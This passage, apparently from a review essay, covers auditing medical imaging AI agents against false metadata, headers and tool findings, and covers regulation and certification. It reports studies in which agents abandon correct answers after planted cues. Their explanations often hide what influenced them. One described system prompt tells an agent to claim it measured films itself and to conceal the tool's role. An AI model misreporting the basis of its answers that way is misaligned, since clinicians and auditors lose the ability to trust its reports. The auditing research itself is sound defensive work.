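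Changing one field in the record that accompanies an image can change a VLM's answer. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs whether medical images were authentic or AI-generated, and changed only the record's "Source" field. When that field described the image as AI-edited, MedGemma-27B's accuracy on authentic chest X-rays dropped from 97.6% to 0%. Across all models and datasets, accuracy on authentic images fell by 61.1% on average.

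A record of where an image came from is arguably legitimate evidence about whether it is authentic, so relying on that field is not clearly a mistake. The task is also not diagnosis. But the experiment shows that an auditor can test a model's reliance on metadata with little effort. The team's remedy includes such a test, which replaces a suspect field with "Unknown" and queries the model again.

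### The order in which evidence arrives

Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, found that the effect of a false header depends on when the model receives it. The model had to check whether two chest CT series covered the same part of the body. For each of 60 pairs, Avelar removed or shifted slices in one series and wrote a header summary that falsely described the pair as complete. The table covers only defects that the model had caught from the image alone, and gives the percentage it then accepted as complete.

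| Model | Header with the image | Header after the model's answer | After the answer, as a tool result | After the answer, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 91 | 52 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 21 | 71 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 43 | 100 | 61 | 1 |

A request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so the models were not changing their answers merely because they were questioned. The decision usually followed whichever came second, the header or the image. When the two Claude models received the false header first and the image second, the image corrected at least 98% of the errors that the header had caused.

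Haiku also rejected 55% of sound pairs when it had only the image, so some of the defects it caught may reflect a tendency to reject. Avelar found the same pattern after keeping only the defects for which the model had accepted the sound version of the pair. The pattern also appeared in 24 unedited pairs that differed in coverage, where Haiku lost 5 of 23 correct detections when the header came with the image and 21 of 23 when it came afterwards.

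The warning told the model to trust the image if it disagreed with the header. This worked well here, but Haiku still followed a false header about 95% of the time when the header described a sound pair as incomplete. Avelar recommends testing such a model with the image alone, with a contradictory header in the same prompt, and with that header given after the model's answer. The controls are a true header after a wrong answer and a neutral request to confirm.

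*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a similar test on radiology questions, with agents built on four Claude models. Each agent answered from the image and then received a false finding. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 abandoned 1 of 13 correct answers when the finding came from a tool, and 10 of 13 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The two versions also differed in format and in whether the agent had to request the finding, so the attribution to a radiologist may not have caused the difference.

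This pilot has only 20 cases. It suggests the opposite of Avelar's result for Sonnet 5.5, which accepted false findings more often from a tool than from a message. The models and tasks differ, so the safest conclusion is that an auditor should deliver each false finding exactly as the hospital's system would.

Roy and colleagues also found that the scoring counted an agent as resisting the false finding even when it had never received it. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in 7 of 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in those cases. Excluding them raises its error rate from 20.0% to 37.5%. An auditor should report separately how often the agent encountered the cue.

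### Whether stated reasons reveal the cue

Agents usually produce a written account of their steps. Relying on it would save auditors a lot of work, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the text and images of chest X-ray questions and examined the explanations of six VLMs. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open models 1.4% on attribution, which measures whether an explanation identifies what influenced the answer. Some open models answered as accurately as the commercial ones, so accuracy did not indicate how faithful a model's explanations were. The automatic attribution scores agreed well with the judgments of four radiologists.

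*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes chest CT reports using ten tools. They added a hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". When the hint was false, the agent kept 83.7% of its originally correct findings, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat, the one-step model that writes the agent's first draft. When a hint did change a finding, the agent acknowledged this in its report or its record of steps 37.0% of the time, so an auditor with the full record would still have missed most of the influence. CT-Chat never acknowledged it, but it writes only a report and has little opportunity to.

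An agent can also give a confident explanation that is wrong. In the pilot by Roy and colleagues, one agent first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape, but after receiving the false finding, it reported that the dome shape was lost. Agents that gave up a correct answer almost never mentioned a conflict and usually cited the image as their reason.

Developers sometimes cause the problem themselves. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) instructs its chest X-ray agent, which gets its measurements from a tool, to speak as if it had examined and measured the film itself and not to mention that anyone supplied the information. An auditor should read the agent's instructions before its explanations.

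A model can also disclose more without relying less on the cues. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM about coloured shapes and marked a wrong answer in the picture. The model chose that answer in 44 of 50 cases, and in 40 of those it did not mention the mark. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times but mentioned neither cue in only 6 of those cases. In 35 of the 49, it mentioned the written hint but not the mark.

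If a model's explanation names a cue, the auditor can test whether that cue affected the answer. But the cue may have had an effect even if the explanation mentions only the lungs. The hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer may be more useful, so auditors should ask the developer for it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which studied questions without images, found that this reasoning mentioned a planted cue far more often than the visible answer did.

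### What regulators ask for

Neither US nor EU rules expressly require a manufacturer to show by intervention what a model's answer depends on. They mainly cover performance, safety and risk management.

| Document | Status | What it covers | Closest it comes to a test of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices | Published August 2026, comments closed October 19 | Risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards | Questions about extra evaluation for agents |
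| FDA draft guidance on AI device software | Draft published January 2025 | Risk and performance over the product's life | Results for subgroups of patients |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In application since May 2021 | Safety, clinical evidence, monitoring | Validation of software for its intended use |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with later dates for medical devices | Data, accuracy, robustness, human oversight | Checks for bias in data and for robustness to errors |

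The FDA (2026) issued the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is not guidance and does not express the FDA's expectations for evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public in the paper, including some on testing a device's competency and on agents.

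According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's proposed framework rates risk by how far the software directs or replaces a decision and by the harm a wrong output could cause. FDA does not specify how much evidence each risk level would need, but it asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

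FDA also recognises that its usual approach may not work. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency's concern that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to make testing on a representative sample practical.

Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes the January 2025 draft as offering a comprehensive approach to managing risk throughout a product's life. Even final FDA guidance consists of recommendations, so it would not make an intervention test compulsory.

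In the EU, an agent that helps to diagnose disease is a medical device, and an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The AI Act classifies such devices as high-risk. The version adopted in 2024 applies its high-risk duties to them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so the date may have changed. The Act does not require swaps and edits, but an assessor could reasonably accept them as evidence of robustness.

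Few products have tested these rules yet. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA has given breakthrough designations to report-drafting models from Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai. A designation gives a company closer contact with FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell the product.

### Outcomes alone, or intervention tests as well

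A regulator could certify an agent on its clinical results and on monitoring after sale, without examining what evidence its answers depend on. The best argument for this is that patients benefit from correct diagnoses, however the model reaches them. Doctors have long used drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed that they worked. Real use also exposes the agent to cues that no auditor would think to list.

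Intervention tests take a lot of work. Testing 20 suspected cues for a single finding, and ruling out an effect on more than 1% of answers for each cue, takes about 12,000 edited films and 12,000 control edits. A report-drafting model covers dozens of findings. The edits may also fail, as many of the lesion erasures by Gurram and colleagues did. Small companies would find these tests harder to afford than large ones.

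Developers would also train their models to pass a required test. This could produce many models like MedScope-4B, which improved on edited images but not on unedited colonoscopy pairs, and certificates that make those models look safer than they are.

One reason to require intervention tests is that outcome data from real use arrive only after patients have been exposed to the errors. Monitoring also depends on someone discovering the correct diagnosis, so a pneumothorax that both the agent and the doctor missed may never be counted. A trial would avoid some of these problems, but its average result can hide poor performance in a small group, such as patients who have no drain yet.

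Good results at one hospital also depend on how that hospital works. If another hospital's software delivers the header after the agent's first answer instead of before it, Avelar's results suggest that the agent could behave quite differently on the same images. Avelar's test would detect this in an afternoon, but a trial at the first hospital would miss it, as would an ordinary external test that kept the first hospital's order.

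Developers could train a model specifically to pass the test, but the auditor can manage this risk by keeping the films secret and including unedited pairs, which is how MedScope-4B's weakness was found.

The burden of testing is a strong argument against requiring edited images but a weak one against requiring changes to text. Changing a header field, swapping a report, delaying a tool's result or substituting another patient's film takes almost no effort, so regulators could reasonably require these tests of every agent. They could reserve image edits for the few cues that clinicians consider most dangerous, and require more of them for riskier products. Neither kind of test replaces clinical results, since an agent can use only legitimate evidence and still misinterpret it.

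FDA's worry about the range of inputs supports both targeted tests and monitoring. If nobody can sample that range properly, a good average on a test set is less reassuring, which favours tests aimed at known dangers. But nobody can list all the dangers either, so monitoring remains necessary. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that FDA was already asking for practical ways to detect changes in performance during real use.

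### What a limited certificate could claim

A certificate could make a claim about named cues, but no set of tests could support the broader claim that an agent "reads the lungs" or is free of shortcuts. The example below is for an invented emergency department agent.

| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4.2 with fixed instructions, version 1.3 of a lung-outlining tool, and access to the header and the latest report |
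| Use | Pneumothorax on frontal chest films of adults in the emergency department |
| Hospitals | A and B, which supplied no training images |
| Cues within the limit | Chest drain on the film, in the report or in both: less than 5 percentage points more changed answers than with the control edit, at 95% confidence |
| Inconclusive | The look of films from portable machines |
| Order of evidence | Header and report before the first answer only |
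| Tool errors | With a wrong lung outline, the agent gives up 4% of its correct answers |
| Weakest planted cue found | A drain on 75% of pneumothorax films in training |
| Clinical results | Sensitivity and specificity at each hospital, with and without a drain |

The entry for the order of evidence limits how a hospital may install the agent. If the software sends the report after the agent's first answer, the certificate does not apply. The inconclusive entry matters just as much to a buyer, because a department that mostly uses portable machines should wait for a better test.

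The certificate should not count the agent's explanations as evidence. It could include how often the explanations disclosed a planted cue, so that doctors know how far to trust them.

### When it should lapse

A certificate should lapse when the model, its instructions or any of its tools changes. Updating the outlining tool alone can change the agent's answers, as the glaucoma results show. After a change to one tool, the auditor may only need to repeat the tests of that step and a sample of complete runs.

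Many agents will use a model that another company supplies and updates. Covington notes that FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. FDA has also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models for manufacturers to cite. For a certificate to mean much, the contract should let the manufacturer keep the tested version or require the supplier to give notice before changing it.

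The hospital can check for unannounced updates by running the same 300 films every month. If no answer changes, an update that affects more than about 1% of answers is unlikely. Answers can vary from run to run without an update, so the hospital first needs to know how many normally do.

Changes at the hospital matter too. A new scanner, record system or policy on when to insert drains can change how often a cue accompanies the disease, or how it reaches the agent. Nobody will notice every such change, so the certificate should also have a fixed end date, perhaps after a year. If monitoring reveals a cluster of errors that share a cue, the hospital should suspend the agent for the affected finding until someone has tested the cue.
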